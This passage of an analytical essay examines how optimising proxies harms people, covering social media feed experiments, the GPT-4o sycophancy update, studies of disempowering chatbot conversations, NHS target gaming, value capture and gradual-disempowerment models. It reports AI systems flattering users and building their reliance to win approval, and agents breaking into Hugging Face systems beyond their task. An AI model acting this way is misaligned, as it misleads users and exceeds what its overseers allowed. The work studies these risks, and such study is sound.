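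Bluesky, a smaller social network, lets outsiders build their own feeds. Northwestern University's *'Diversifying' social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026) describes an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, led by William Brady. An engagement-ranked feed showed about 37 per cent more moral outrage and political content than a chronological one before the 2024 election, and nearly 80 per cent more after it. People using the engagement-ranked feed came to see their network as more hostile to the other party, but they did not significantly change what they posted, liked or shared. Brady's team also built a feed that limited the influence of extremely active posters and toxic posts. After the election, people enjoyed Bluesky more with this feed than with the engagement-ranked one.

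### Why the experiments disagree

The four experiments below all measured affective polarisation, and two of them found no effect.

| Experiment | What changed in the feed | Length of the change | Effect on affective polarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and colleagues | Newest posts instead of ranked ones | 3 months | None detected |
| Gauthier and colleagues | Ranking switched on or off | 7 weeks | None detected |
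| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile posts moved down | 1 week | 2.1 degrees warmer to the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | Constructive posts or news moved up or added | Up to 6 months | Gap between the parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

The type of change to the feed explains the pattern better than the length of the experiment, since the shortest and the longest experiments both found an effect. Those two changed the kind of post that people saw. A chronological feed removes the company's ranking but not the hostile posts, and on Facebook and Instagram it brought in more politics.

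The results also depend on what researchers ask and when. Gauthier and colleagues found that people's opinions on current events changed but their feelings about the parties did not, so a survey that covered only the parties would have shown no change. Milli and colleagues asked for reactions straight after each tweet, when they are likely to be strongest. In Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, people who saw fewer hostile posts reported less anger while using the feed, but not in a survey afterwards.

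A more basic limitation is that each of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people and left the platform as it was. A politician who writes insults because they spread widely has no reason to stop when a few thousand users see fewer of them. If a platform changed its ranking for everyone, politicians and journalists might write differently, and then even a chronological feed would contain different posts. Stray and colleagues expect the effect on polarisation to be larger in that case. Their prediction is reasonable, but only the companies could test it.

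So far, the evidence that engagement ranking exposes people to angrier politics is much stronger than the evidence that this exposure changes them. A shift of one or two degrees on a 100-degree scale is small, even if it equals a few years of the national trend. The claim that social media proves proxies are already taking away people's control over society depends on platform-wide effects that nobody has measured.

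### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A chatbot can fail in a similar way by telling people what they want to hear, which researchers call *sycophancy*. In laboratory experiments, models trained on simulated users' ratings had already learned to manipulate the users most susceptible to it. A milder case reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then one of the models behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

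OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, for things such as correctness, safety and user approval. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is informative, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the new signal and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

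Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. It also tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial measured things like thumbs-up ratings and usage, so in Christiano's terms, OpenAI was checking the proxy that had caused the problem against another that was wrong in the same direction.

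The only warning came from some of OpenAI's expert testers, who said that the model felt slightly off, though they did not name sycophancy as the problem. The company followed the numbers over their impressions.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, so that night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day. It promised to test for sycophancy in future and to block a release if testers judge it unfit, even when the measurements look good.

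This is one of the better cases against step 4, since OpenAI noticed a bad proxy and removed its effects within a week, although its measurements had favoured the update. But the circumstances were unusually helpful. The change was sudden and conspicuous, people could compare the new model with the one they had used a few days earlier, and the company still had the old version ready. If the model had become slightly more flattering with every update for two years, there would have been no obvious moment to object and no recent version without the problem.

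### Conversations that users rated highly

Anthropic has looked for slower, less visible harm in its own product. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) had Claude models classify 1.5 million conversations between Claude and members of the public from one week in December 2025. The paper defines a person as *situationally disempowered* to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions do not fit their values. This differs from the sense of disempowerment used so far, because a badly misled person can still have money and a vote.

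A transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, they rated the potential to distort someone's beliefs as severe if Claude confirmed a delusion. They also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message Claude had written.

| What the conversation contained | Roughly how often |
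|---|---|
| A severely vulnerable user, for example in an acute crisis | 1 in 300 |
| Severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 1 in 5,600 |

These rates are low, but Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential to distort beliefs. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment of some kind, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software.

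In some of the worst cases, Claude confirmed users' beliefs that relatives or intelligence agencies were persecuting them. In others, it wrote users' romantic messages word for word, and some of those users later said things like "it wasn't me". Claude seldom invented the falsehoods. More often, users asked for confirmation, got it and built on it.

Sharma and colleagues then examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, and to those in which they seemed to have adopted a false belief. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of having acted or judged against their own values, which often included an expression of regret. A company can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users have recognised, but the ratings are misleadingly high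 when the harm is a false belief. This is direct evidence for step 4 from real rather than simulated users.

Training on human preferences does not necessarily make the problem worse. The researchers took 360 prompts written to elicit disempowering answers and used one of Anthropic's reward models to pick the best of up to 32 answers to each. Choosing from more answers neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering answers by much. The reward model did better than raw thumbs-up ratings would suggest, but it did not correct the problem.

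The study is also limited to Claude, and it treats each conversation separately, so it misses anyone who came to regret the advice and never returned to say so. People who rate conversations may not be typical users. In the rated conversations, the potential for disempowerment rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues cannot tell whether this was because the models changed, because different people were giving ratings, or because users had become more willing to confide in a chatbot.

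Myra Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects people by choosing at random who received it. Their paper, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), reports two experiments with 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again. A company that optimised for satisfaction or repeat visits would therefore have selected the version that made its users less willing to resolve their conflicts.

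### Who corrects a proxy, and against what interest

Companies have a financial reason to keep such proxies. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025) explains that social media platforms earn the vast majority of their revenue from advertising, which depends on people spending time there and seeing adverts. Even the small effects in the experiments could matter to these companies. If 100 million people each spent 0.37 minutes less on Facebook a day, the company would lose more than 600,000 hours of attention daily.

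But profit and the public good conflict less directly than this suggests. Most of the alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested increased the time people spent on X, which they take as evidence that a platform's existing ranking is not always the most profitable one. Facebook's experience also supports this. The Washington Post reported in 2021 that the company at first counted the angry face and other emoji reactions as five likes each, and that staff warned this could favour harmful posts. Facebook lowered the angry face's weight in stages and set it to zero only in September 2020, about three years later. People then saw less misinformation and graphic violence, and were as active as before.

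If that account is right, Facebook put off a fix for three years and then lost almost nothing by making it. Greed alone does not explain such a delay. A company that judges every change by engagement will be slow to try one with no obvious benefit for engagement, and it will not discover how little it would lose until it tries.

Outsiders can sometimes repair feeds themselves. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports that people often ask Stray's team whether a platform would really adopt rankings like theirs. Some members of the team are now building GreenEarth, an open-source system that will offer such feeds to users of Bluesky and related apps. They can do this because Bluesky lets people choose feeds made by others. On Facebook and X, the researchers had to rely on a browser extension, which reached only volunteers and did not work on phones, where people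 do most of their scrolling.

Correction took five days for GPT-4o and about three years for the weight a feed gave to an emoji. OpenAI's mistake was obvious to anyone who read a few conversations, whereas a feed's faults appear only in averages over many people, and no user can see the feed they would otherwise have had. Differences in commercial interest were probably not the main reason one correction was faster, since OpenAI also had evidence that users liked the version it withdrew.

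### Acemoglu's case for narrower systems

In an opinion article, *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) argues that AI companies are repeating the mistakes of social media with more capable technology. Reinforcement learning, he writes, relentlessly pursues imperfect measures such as user approval, engagement and the rate of completed tasks, and the results include flattery, cheating and overconfident wrong answers. In one of his examples, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. One agent acknowledged in its written reasoning that this was outside its task, but continued because the task was otherwise impossible and its "peers" were "doing it".

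Acemoglu worries about "distorted intelligence". Companies retrain one large model for many different tasks, and each new target may distort how the model behaves on everything else. He presents this as a suspicion, since the models are too complex for anyone to be sure. He sees no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models will escape human control. To address the distortion, he proposes confining models to clearly defined areas, such as legal work, and training them on simpler measures that are harder to game.

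The first half of this advice has some support. Some laboratory work suggests that varied training favours a general habit of seeking reward. If so, training a separate system for each job should weaken that habit. A legal model that learned to please its graders would also have fewer ways to do damage than a general model with internet access.

Simpler measures are a more doubtful remedy. A simple measure may be hard to fake and still leave out most of what people want, and in the stylised recommender model such omissions caused the harm. Social media is therefore an awkward example for Acemoglu. Ranking a feed is a narrow job, and clicks are among the simplest measures, yet Facebook's feed rewarded outrage for years without any general intelligence involved.

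## Evidence from institutions run by numerical targets

People ran large organisations by crude measures, such as the Bank of England's money targets, long before software did. If AI amplifies a weakness that institutions already have, their record should show how serious that weakness is when people do the optimising. The English health service of the 2000s is an unusually useful case because Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had similar services without the same system of targets.

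### Star ratings in the English health service

From 2001 the government published an annual star rating for each health care organisation in England. Each rating condensed about 50 targets and indicators into a single score (Bevan and Hood, 2006, *What's Measured Is What Matters*). Managers with poor scores risked being publicly shamed and sacked, and critics called the system "targets and terror".

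Many of the targets were for waiting times. The longest permitted wait for a planned hospital admission fell from 18 months in 2000 to 18 weeks in 2008, according to the Office of Health Economics' *You Don't Always Get What You Want*. Bevan and Hood collected the reported results up to 2004 and evidence of gaming.

| Target | Reported improvement | Evidence of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency patients leave the department within four hours | The share staying longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, and cancelled operations while performance was under measurement |
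| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | The worst services rose from about 40% to nearly 70% | A third of services had "corrected" some response times to under eight minutes |
| Nobody waits longer than a set time for planned admission | By March 2003 almost nobody had waited over a year | Nine hospital organisations had improperly adjusted their lists |

The ambulance target dated from 1996, but response times improved sharply only after it became a key part of the star ratings. The other UK countries had the same target, but Bevan and Hamblin (2009) note in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls* that only England built it into a ranking.

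Some of the gaming hurt patients. One major hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which the target did not cover. At least 25 patients lost their vision over two years as a result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model predicts this outcome when a proxy leaves something out, although the resource here was doctors' time.

### Whether patients gained

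The official figures overstated hospitals' performance. In 2004/05, hospitals reported that 96 per cent of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in an independent survey said that they had. The survey figure had still risen from 69 per cent two years earlier.

In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) estimated the targets' effect on waits for planned admissions by subtracting the change in Scottish waits from the change in English ones. This removed the effect of anything that influenced both countries equally. They estimated that the targets reduced waits by an average of 13 days, and the longest waits by much more. Relative to Scotland, the share of patients waiting over six months fell by 6 or 7 percentage points, according to a summary by the Office of Health Economics (2016).

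English hospitals also treated more planned patients without treating fewer emergencies. Propper and colleagues found no sign that hospitals had reordered their lists to treat people close to the time limit before people in greater need. Hospitals did manipulate the lists by suspending or removing patients, but this did no harm on the measures of quality the researchers examined.

However, such measures can miss serious harm to a small group. If 25 people lose their sight in a country that treats millions, national death rates will not change. Bevan and Hood point out that a top-rated hospital could contain a scandalously bad department.

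The four-hour target for emergency departments seems to have done more good than its critics expected. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2019) examined the number of patients leaving at each point in their wait, which had a very large spike at four hours. They used this method because the target applied to all of England at once and no systematic records of waiting times existed from before it, so they could not compare hospitals with and without the target. They estimated the smooth curve that would have existed without the target to work out roughly how many patients the hospitals had hurried through. They then estimated how the target had changed treatment and death rates.

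The target shortened waits by an average of 21 minutes for the patients it affected, and their death rate was 14 per cent lower after 30 days and 3 per cent lower after a year. Doctors also admitted more patients to wards, often apparently just to meet the deadline, which raised government payments for inpatient care by about 5 per cent. Gruber and colleagues credit the shorter waits, not the extra admissions, with saving lives, because the effect on deaths varied between groups whose waits changed by different amounts but did not vary between groups whose chances of admission changed by different amounts.

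These estimates depend on the assumption that the patients whom hospitals hurried were otherwise similar to the rest. Gruber and colleagues compared the two groups on several characteristics and found little difference. But the benefit may not occur everywhere. Open Forum reports that a large study of a similar four-hour rule in Australia found less overcrowding but was inconclusive on deaths within 30 days.

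The English evidence therefore supports step 2 of the argument, that the proxy separates from the goal, much better than step 3, that further optimisation makes outcomes worse as measured by the goal. Staff falsified records and admitted people unnecessarily, yet patients on average seem to have been better off. One reason is that shorter waits are valuable in themselves, so hospitals that met the target honestly helped patients by doing so. In *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* (2009), Bevan, who had documented the gaming three years earlier, answered "no" and argued that targets had brought real improvements in care.

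### Who noticed the gaming

Much of the evidence of gaming came from people who worked in the system or inspected it. At the eye department, staff had recorded the harm on clinical incident forms. Of the nine organisations that adjusted their waiting lists, four identified the problem themselves and five admitted it only after outsiders pressed them. Doctors told their professional association about the cancelled operations. Patients also noticed the effects of targets. During the 2005 election campaign, a voter told the prime minister, Tony Blair, that a target for family doctors to see patients within 48 hours had led many practices to refuse appointments more than two days ahead. Blair seemed not to know this was happening.

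But these discoveries were haphazard, because nobody systematically audited the figures behind the ratings. Auditors who spot-checked 41 hospital organisations in 2002 found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood suggest the cynical explanation that audits were lacking because ministers wanted good figures and had little reason to look for evidence against them.

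They compare this to the Soviet Union, where factories worked to production targets for about 60 years. A factory director who beat a target by a wide margin could expect a harder one next year, so a prudent director exceeded the plan by 5 per cent but never by 25. Public criticism in the media curbed gaming somewhat, but the officials who supervised factories depended on the same indicators of success, so they tolerated gaming or even encouraged it. This shared interest makes the Soviet case the better evidence for step 4, that people do not correct the proxy in time. It is poor evidence for step 5, because Soviet citizens had little say over their government for reasons unrelated to production targets.

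Bevan and Hood wanted to keep targets, because the alternatives had failed in other ways. They recommended proper audits, less predictable monitoring and more visits in person. Visits help partly because staff talk to inspectors. In the United States and Australia, nursing home inspectors rarely leave without a useful tip-off from someone who works there. But at the time, English regulators were moving towards self-assessment and data they could collect without visiting.

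The government did revise the targets. It announced the end of star ratings, and in 2010 it lowered the share of emergency patients that hospitals had to deal with within four hours from 98 to 95 per cent. By 2022, health service leaders were planning to drop the four-hour target. Black (2022), in *Long delays to admission in emergency departments cause higher mortality*, objected that waits much longer than four hours lead to more deaths among patients who need admission. A proxy can be worth keeping even if it is arbitrary and easy to game, so people who correct proxies can also mistakenly remove one that works.

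### Law schools and their ranking

Fewer people seem to have resisted the measure in American law schools. *Value Capture*, by the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen (2024), draws on a study by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder of the law school ranking in the magazine US News and World Report. Before the ranking existed, some schools specialised in academic research, some in corporate law and others in serving poor communities nearby. Applicants had to find out what each school was like and think about what sort of lawyer they wanted to be.

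The law school ranking depends mainly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. A school that spent its money on something else, such as helping local people who could not afford a lawyer, fell in the ranking and quickly lost donations and applicants. Espeland and Sauder report that most schools gave up their distinctive missions and reorganised admissions and teaching around the formula.

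University rankings have also encouraged gaming. According to Publishers Weekly's review of Nguyen's 2026 book *The Score*, rankings favoured institutions with high rejection rates, and many responded by inviting unqualified students to apply so that they could reject more people.

The damage done by the law school ranking is harder to measure, because legal education has no equivalent of the death rate. Some applicants may have chosen better with a ranking than they would have from brochures. The loss of variety suggests that schools gave up something their staff had valued, but it does not show that graduates became worse lawyers.

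Nguyen is more interested in what happened to the applicants. Law school administrators could dislike the ranking and follow it only because they needed the money. Some applicants also had practical reasons to care about it, since employers looked at it too. But most seemed to want to attend the "best" school and to assume that the ranking determined which school that was.

### Value capture

Nguyen calls this *value capture*. It happens when a person or group with rich or still-developing values encounters a simplified version of them outside and lets that version dominate their decisions without adapting it. Nguyen describes two friends of a relative who refused to go to the opera on a European holiday because it would not add enough steps to their Fitbits. They probably never decided that steps mattered more than art or friendship.

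People can use a proxy without value capture if they keep judging it by their original goal. Someone who wants to feel healthier might count steps for a few months and then ask whether they feel better. If their knees hurt and they are miserable, they can stop counting or choose another measure. A captured person judges how well things are going by the step count, so sore knees no longer seem like a reason to change the measure.

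This matters for step 4 because people correct a proxy only if they can see that it has departed from something they care about. Suppose the managers of that eye department had come to believe that good care meant nothing more than seeing new patients quickly. They would have felt no conflict between the target and their duty. They would have read the incident forms as complaints about a successful department, and no one would have had to suppress them.

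People may not realise that this has happened to them. Nguyen describes academics who sincerely say they value truth and understanding, but judge each article by its citations and the rank of the journal. If asked whether their values had changed, they would honestly say no.

Value capture can also happen to groups. The United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries by quality of life. The committee behind it published a long report explaining that the ranking was a gross simplification. Governments largely ignored the report and worked hard to climb the ranking, although a higher place brought no concrete reward.

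Nguyen argues that better metrics would not solve the problem, because large institutions need measures that strangers can apply in the same way everywhere. Land in England was once measured in hides. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than in poor country, and only local people could say how big one was. An acre is the same size everywhere, which makes it easy to administer from a distance, but acreage is a much poorer guide to whether a family can live on the land.

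Numbers are also attractive because they are easy to understand and defend. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha Mounk, Nguyen cites the historian Theodore Porter, who asked why officials use numbers even when they know the measures are bad. A calculation can also hide the judgement behind it. Porchlight Books' *Objectivity Laundering* calls this "burying the values", since people forget that somebody chose what to count.

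Nguyen's account explains how correction could fail, but is less useful for estimating how often it does, because the evidence is mostly case studies and personal experience. To test the claim properly, researchers would need to follow people before and after they start using a metric and see whether they become less able to recognise when it is failing them.

### In defence of simple measures

Neth agrees that something goes wrong in these cases but doubts that distortion alone explains it. Every proxy distorts our values to some extent, but proxies also help people make decisions when their true values are too complicated to measure. A health minister dividing a budget cannot measure everything patients want from a hospital, and waiting times are probably a better guide than guesswork or favouritism. Neth therefore asks when maximising a proxy leads to bad outcomes.

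Nguyen does not think that metrics are always harmful, though Neth's reply would be a good one to anyone who did. Nguyen accepts that some goals, such as vaccinating a population or cutting carbon emissions, need a precise target that everyone shares. He proposes *value federalism*, in which people pursue some values on a large scale and leave others, such as what they want from exercise or music, for individuals and small communities to work out. Neth and Nguyen can also both be right about the same measure. Neth's reply concerns whether a proxy is useful, while value capture is dangerous in step 4 because it makes people less likely to notice when the proxy stops being useful.

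Another objection is that people often choose to let a metric capture their values. They buy a Fitbit because they know a score will get them to exercise. Nguyen replies that consent doesn't make the value fit the person any better, and that the buyer can only accept the whole package or refuse it. That seems right about fit, but the objection still has some force, because someone who chose a metric for a reason may remember that reason and return to it.

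People can also recover from value capture. 99% Invisible's *The Score* describes how Nguyen spent about ten years chasing success by the standards of academic philosophy, grew so bored with his work that he nearly left the profession, and then ignored the metrics and wrote about what interested him. Like the incident forms at the eye department, his boredom was a sign of failure that did not depend on the metric. This is encouraging, but ten years is a long time, and people are more likely to notice their own boredom than harm to strangers.

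### Replacing the people who objected

The cases above are too few to establish how institutions usually behave. They suggest that targets often distort the work but sometimes help anyway, and that correcting the distortion depends heavily on people inside the system who still care about the goal. Bevan and Hood describe a London hospital that twice reported failures in its own heart and lung transplant programme and suspended the operations before the government stepped in, although no star rating would have rewarded it for doing so.

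Correction would work less well if AI systems did more of the optimising, though this is an inference rather than a finding. One reason to expect this is that software can adapt to a target faster than people can revise it. The English government tightened its waiting targets about once a year, and the spot checks at 41 organisations took about six months. In that time, booking software could try thousands of ways of arranging appointments and keep whichever produced the best figures. For Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's guarantee to hold, people would then have to revise the target far more often than any ministry does.

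The staff who pursued the targets also saw the patients. A nurse who cancels follow-up appointments may meet a patient who is going blind, and can object, refuse or report the problem. Software rewarded for getting new patients seen promptly would do none of this unless somebody had built it to. An institution that no longer needed human labour would have no staff to raise such concerns.

Developers could build software that keeps complete records of its decisions, which would make it easier to audit than a hospital where someone quietly changes a recorded response time from eight and a half minutes to seven. An AI auditor could also read every incident form in the country. But an auditor that had learned to please a grader who wanted good figures would be in much the same position as the Soviet officials who supervised the factories.

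## Whether damage to human goods becomes loss of control

A nurse can object to a harmful target partly because the hospital needs nurses. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) applies similar reasoning to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people for long without harming themselves. If AI removes that dependence, they could stop serving people without anyone planning it.

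This is the most developed case for step 5 of the argument, that the loss extends to people's power to steer society. People who are no longer needed may also find it harder to insist on correcting the proxy, which bears on step 4, that people do not correct it in time.

### How an economy comes to need people less

Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US GDP, and about 60 per cent of GDP has gone to labour for over a century. Most of the economy therefore consists of people making things for other people. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of coffee. Farmers, drivers and baristas don't need to care whether a stranger gets coffee, because they supply it mostly for the money. Their customers can pay because they earn money from their own work.

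Earlier machines took over some tasks, such as weaving or arithmetic, and people moved on to others. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to compete with people across nearly all mental work, which would leave few jobs to move to. A firm that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to faster rivals. Firms would also stop training people for work they expected AI to do soon, and so come to depend on AI even earlier. As wages shrank, most households would spend less, and companies would have less reason to make what those households wanted.

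Governments could also become less responsive to their citizens. They have needed citizens to pay taxes, fight in armies and staff offices, which gave rulers a reason to educate people and extend political rights. States that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to be less responsive to them. The same might be true of a state that lived on taxes from AI companies and had automated its police. In culture, an ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading it.

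### Becoming richer with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues use the term *relative disempowerment* for a future in which people stay rich, or become richer, but direct a shrinking share of the economy. In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet basic needs even though the economy as a whole is wealthy. The table illustrates both with invented figures for households that live mainly on wages or state support.

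| | Today | Relative disempowerment | Absolute disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total income in the economy | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Share these households receive | 60% | 12% | 6% |
| Their income | 60 | 120 | 60 |
| Price of necessities compared with today | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Necessities they could buy | 60 | 120 | 12 |

Under relative disempowerment, these households are twice as well off, and a survey of living standards would show excellent results. But 88 per cent of income goes elsewhere, so companies have much less reason to consider what these households want. Under absolute disempowerment, AI companies have also bid up the price of land and energy, so the same income as today buys only a fifth as much.

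The rest of the income might still go to the people who own AI companies. That would concentrate power dangerously, but humanity as a whole would not have lost control. Kulveit and colleagues reply that AI labour may be too fast, large and complex for owners to oversee. They also cite Millidge's comparison with England's landed aristocracy, which started out in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. The comparison is useful, but the entrepreneurs were people with ambitions of their own. Owners would lose power to AI systems only if they delegated so much that they could no longer direct what their property did.

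### Bad measures and lost jobs

Much of this could happen without any misspecified proxy. Suppose every AI accountant and AI lorry driver did exactly what its employer wanted. Workers would still lose their wages and their power to strike, and governments would rely less on their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues stress that society could drift away from human interests even if each AI system did its job as specified.

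A separate claim about proxies is that AI systems will follow society's existing bad incentives more effectively than people do. The tobacco industry, for example, used its money for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes. A tobacco company with better tools for lobbying and advertising could do more harm of this kind even if it still employed thousands of people. But those employees could strike, resign or talk to a journalist.

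Job losses and bad proxies can also make each other worse. Profit is a tolerable proxy for what people want as long as most customers are people with money to spend. A company that replaces its staff with AI barely affects its own sales, but if every company does it, most people have less to spend and profit depends less on what they need, even though companies still calculate it the same way. Those people also lose the bargaining power they could have used to demand a better measure.

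Because of this distinction, widespread job losses would be evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' overall case but would not confirm that bad proxies disempower people. If developers learned to specify every AI system's objective perfectly, bad proxies would do less harm, but people could still become unnecessary.

### How repairs happen and what could block them

People often repair bad proxies. YouTube's recommendation system at first maximised clicks, and the company later changed it to learn from human feedback. Banning social media would be very hard, but changing how a feed chooses what to show is much easier. Similarly, a society could depend completely on AI and still be able to correct what its AI systems optimise.

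*Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) lists five mechanisms that could nevertheless produce *lock-in*, a state in which the people living under a bad arrangement can no longer reverse it. The table pairs each mechanism with one of Clarke's historical precedents.

| Mechanism | How it blocks repair | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Competition | Anyone who gives up the proxy alone falls behind | Each Māori chief in New Zealand needed guns |
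| Regulatory capture | People who profit from the proxy oppose new rules | Action on climate change |
| Genuine ambiguity | Most measures are improving, so people disagree about whether anything is wrong | Trade with the British at first made Māori better off |
| Dependence | Society can no longer function without the system | Farming peoples lost the skills of hunting and gathering |
| Opposition | The AI systems themselves resist the repair | The British turned to manipulation, confiscation and war |

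Clarke's example of competition is police departments that use software to predict crime. Some of this software is biased against people of colour, and nobody knows how to make a program pursue fairness. A police chief with a small budget and a target for reported crime still does better by using the cheap software than by hiring staff to think about bias. If the chief stops using the software, reported crime will probably rise and the chief's career will suffer.

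In the comments, Rohin Shah asked whether people would really prefer more crime, higher costs and purely human bias if they thought it through. Clarke accepted the point but added that choosing the software now may entrench it or set a precedent for more powerful systems. The case was ambiguous enough that two people who both worry about AI could not easily say whether this proxy was doing more harm than good.

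A sceptic can accept all five mechanisms and still doubt that a bad proxy would become permanent. Competition, lobbying and disagreement have delayed reforms throughout history, and it is not obvious why they should become impossible to overcome. Depending on AI makes it hard to remove, but not necessarily hard to improve. If the AI systems resist being corrected, they are hostile AI. On this view, bad proxies lead to permanent loss of control only through systems that seek power.

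This objection is strong as long as people keep the skill and judgement to recognise a fault and fix it. They could lose both during a long delay. Employees may forget how to do the work without AI, and voters or officials may come to rely on AI to judge whether anything is wrong. People may also have adopted the measure as their own idea of success, as happens in value capture.

### When institutions forget how to object

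*Policy myopia* is the habit of dealing with visible crises while neglecting slower, less visible dangers. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, argues that it could make governments lose the ability to challenge AI. If AI systems select information by how much attention it attracts, attention becomes a proxy for importance. Officials respond to whatever is most alarming that week, and experts in prevention leave or move to emergency work. With fewer people able to judge a recommendation, institutions delegate more decisions to AI, and their remaining experts get less practice.

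Sahoo turns this into a simple model of an institution's capacity to contest AI recommendations. If the institution delegates every decision, capacity falls by 8 per cent a year. Delegating half of them halves this loss. Capacity falls by another 9 per cent a year if the institution doesn't use what remains. An institution that delegates everything and never uses its remaining capacity has about 6 per cent of the original left after 15 years. Sahoo estimates that institutions would pass a point of no return after 15 to 20 years. With faster or slower rates of loss, the estimate ranges from 8 to 50 years.

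These dates deserve little weight. The equation for capacity has no term for hiring, training or rebuilding, so capacity can only stay the same or fall. Sahoo assumes that below some level, rebuilding would cost more than institutions are willing to pay, which is roughly what the model was meant to show. The rates of loss come from studies of other things, such as outsourcing and individual memory.

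Sahoo's historical check also contains an error. It puts US federal spending on prevention in 2007 at $150 billion and describes this as about 86 per cent of the federal budget, but that budget was well over $2 trillion.

The mechanism is still plausible without the dates. A tax office that let software decide every appeal for 20 years might well have nobody left who could explain why a decision was wrong. But it could retrain people, as organisations often do after losing staff, and the model gives no reason to think retraining would fail.

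### An adviser that people stop checking

People can also lose influence to a system that only gives advice, even though they remain free to ignore it. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks an AI assistant for driving directions. The directions are usually right, so the person stops checking them. A year later, the person has the same goals but can no longer find the way alone.

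Oberman's model describes a series of rounds in which the person either follows the advice or does what they would have done anyway. The chance that they follow it in round t is εₜ. It changes according to the equation

εₜ₊₁ = (1 − δ)εₜ + η(1 − εₜ).

Here δ is how fast reliance fades, and η is how strongly the adviser's latest message encourages reliance. Flattering or engaging messages have a high η. Because η multiplies 1 − εₜ, a new message adds little to the reliance of a person who already follows most advice.

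The adviser's reward is the person's approval. A straightforward answer gets the most approval at the time, but people who rely on the adviser more also approve of it more. A message that builds reliance therefore gets less approval now but leads to more later.

In Oberman's numerical example, such a message lowers approval by 0.1 units. Starting from no reliance, it also raises ε by 0.01, which adds 0.01 units of approval in every later round. Reliance doesn't fade, and the adviser values each round 5 per cent less than the one before. If the relationship lasts 15 rounds, the first message's gains over the 14 later rounds are worth about 0.097 units, slightly less than the 0.1 lost. With 16 rounds, they are worth about 0.102. The extra round therefore changes the best strategy from never building reliance to building it, although the adviser's objective is the same.

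If the relationship has no end date, the adviser builds reliance for 64 rounds and stops when the person follows its advice about 47 per cent of the time. If it values each round only 1 per cent less than the one before, it continues until the person follows its advice about 90 per cent of the time. In this example, the advice always steers the person from a hard task they value to an easy one worth nothing to them, so the value they can be sure of getting falls by the same percentage.

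A safety test at launch would miss this because no single message can change the person's behaviour by more than their current level of reliance, which is low at the start. Oberman considers two other safeguards. A cap on reliance would limit how much control the person can lose from that point on, and a reset after every 15 rounds would remove the incentive to build reliance. Neither would reverse decisions the person had already made on bad advice. A reset may also be difficult, because erasing the assistant's memory would leave the person's habits in place.

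The model leaves out one of the main benefits of advice, which is that people can use it to improve their own plans, for example by guessing from a suggested turn that there is traffic ahead. Oberman also assumes that approval rises with reliance and that the adviser plans perfectly. The first assumption has some support, since people in experiments preferred flattering chatbots and wanted to use them again. But the result depends on how quickly reliance grows or fades, which nobody has measured in practice.

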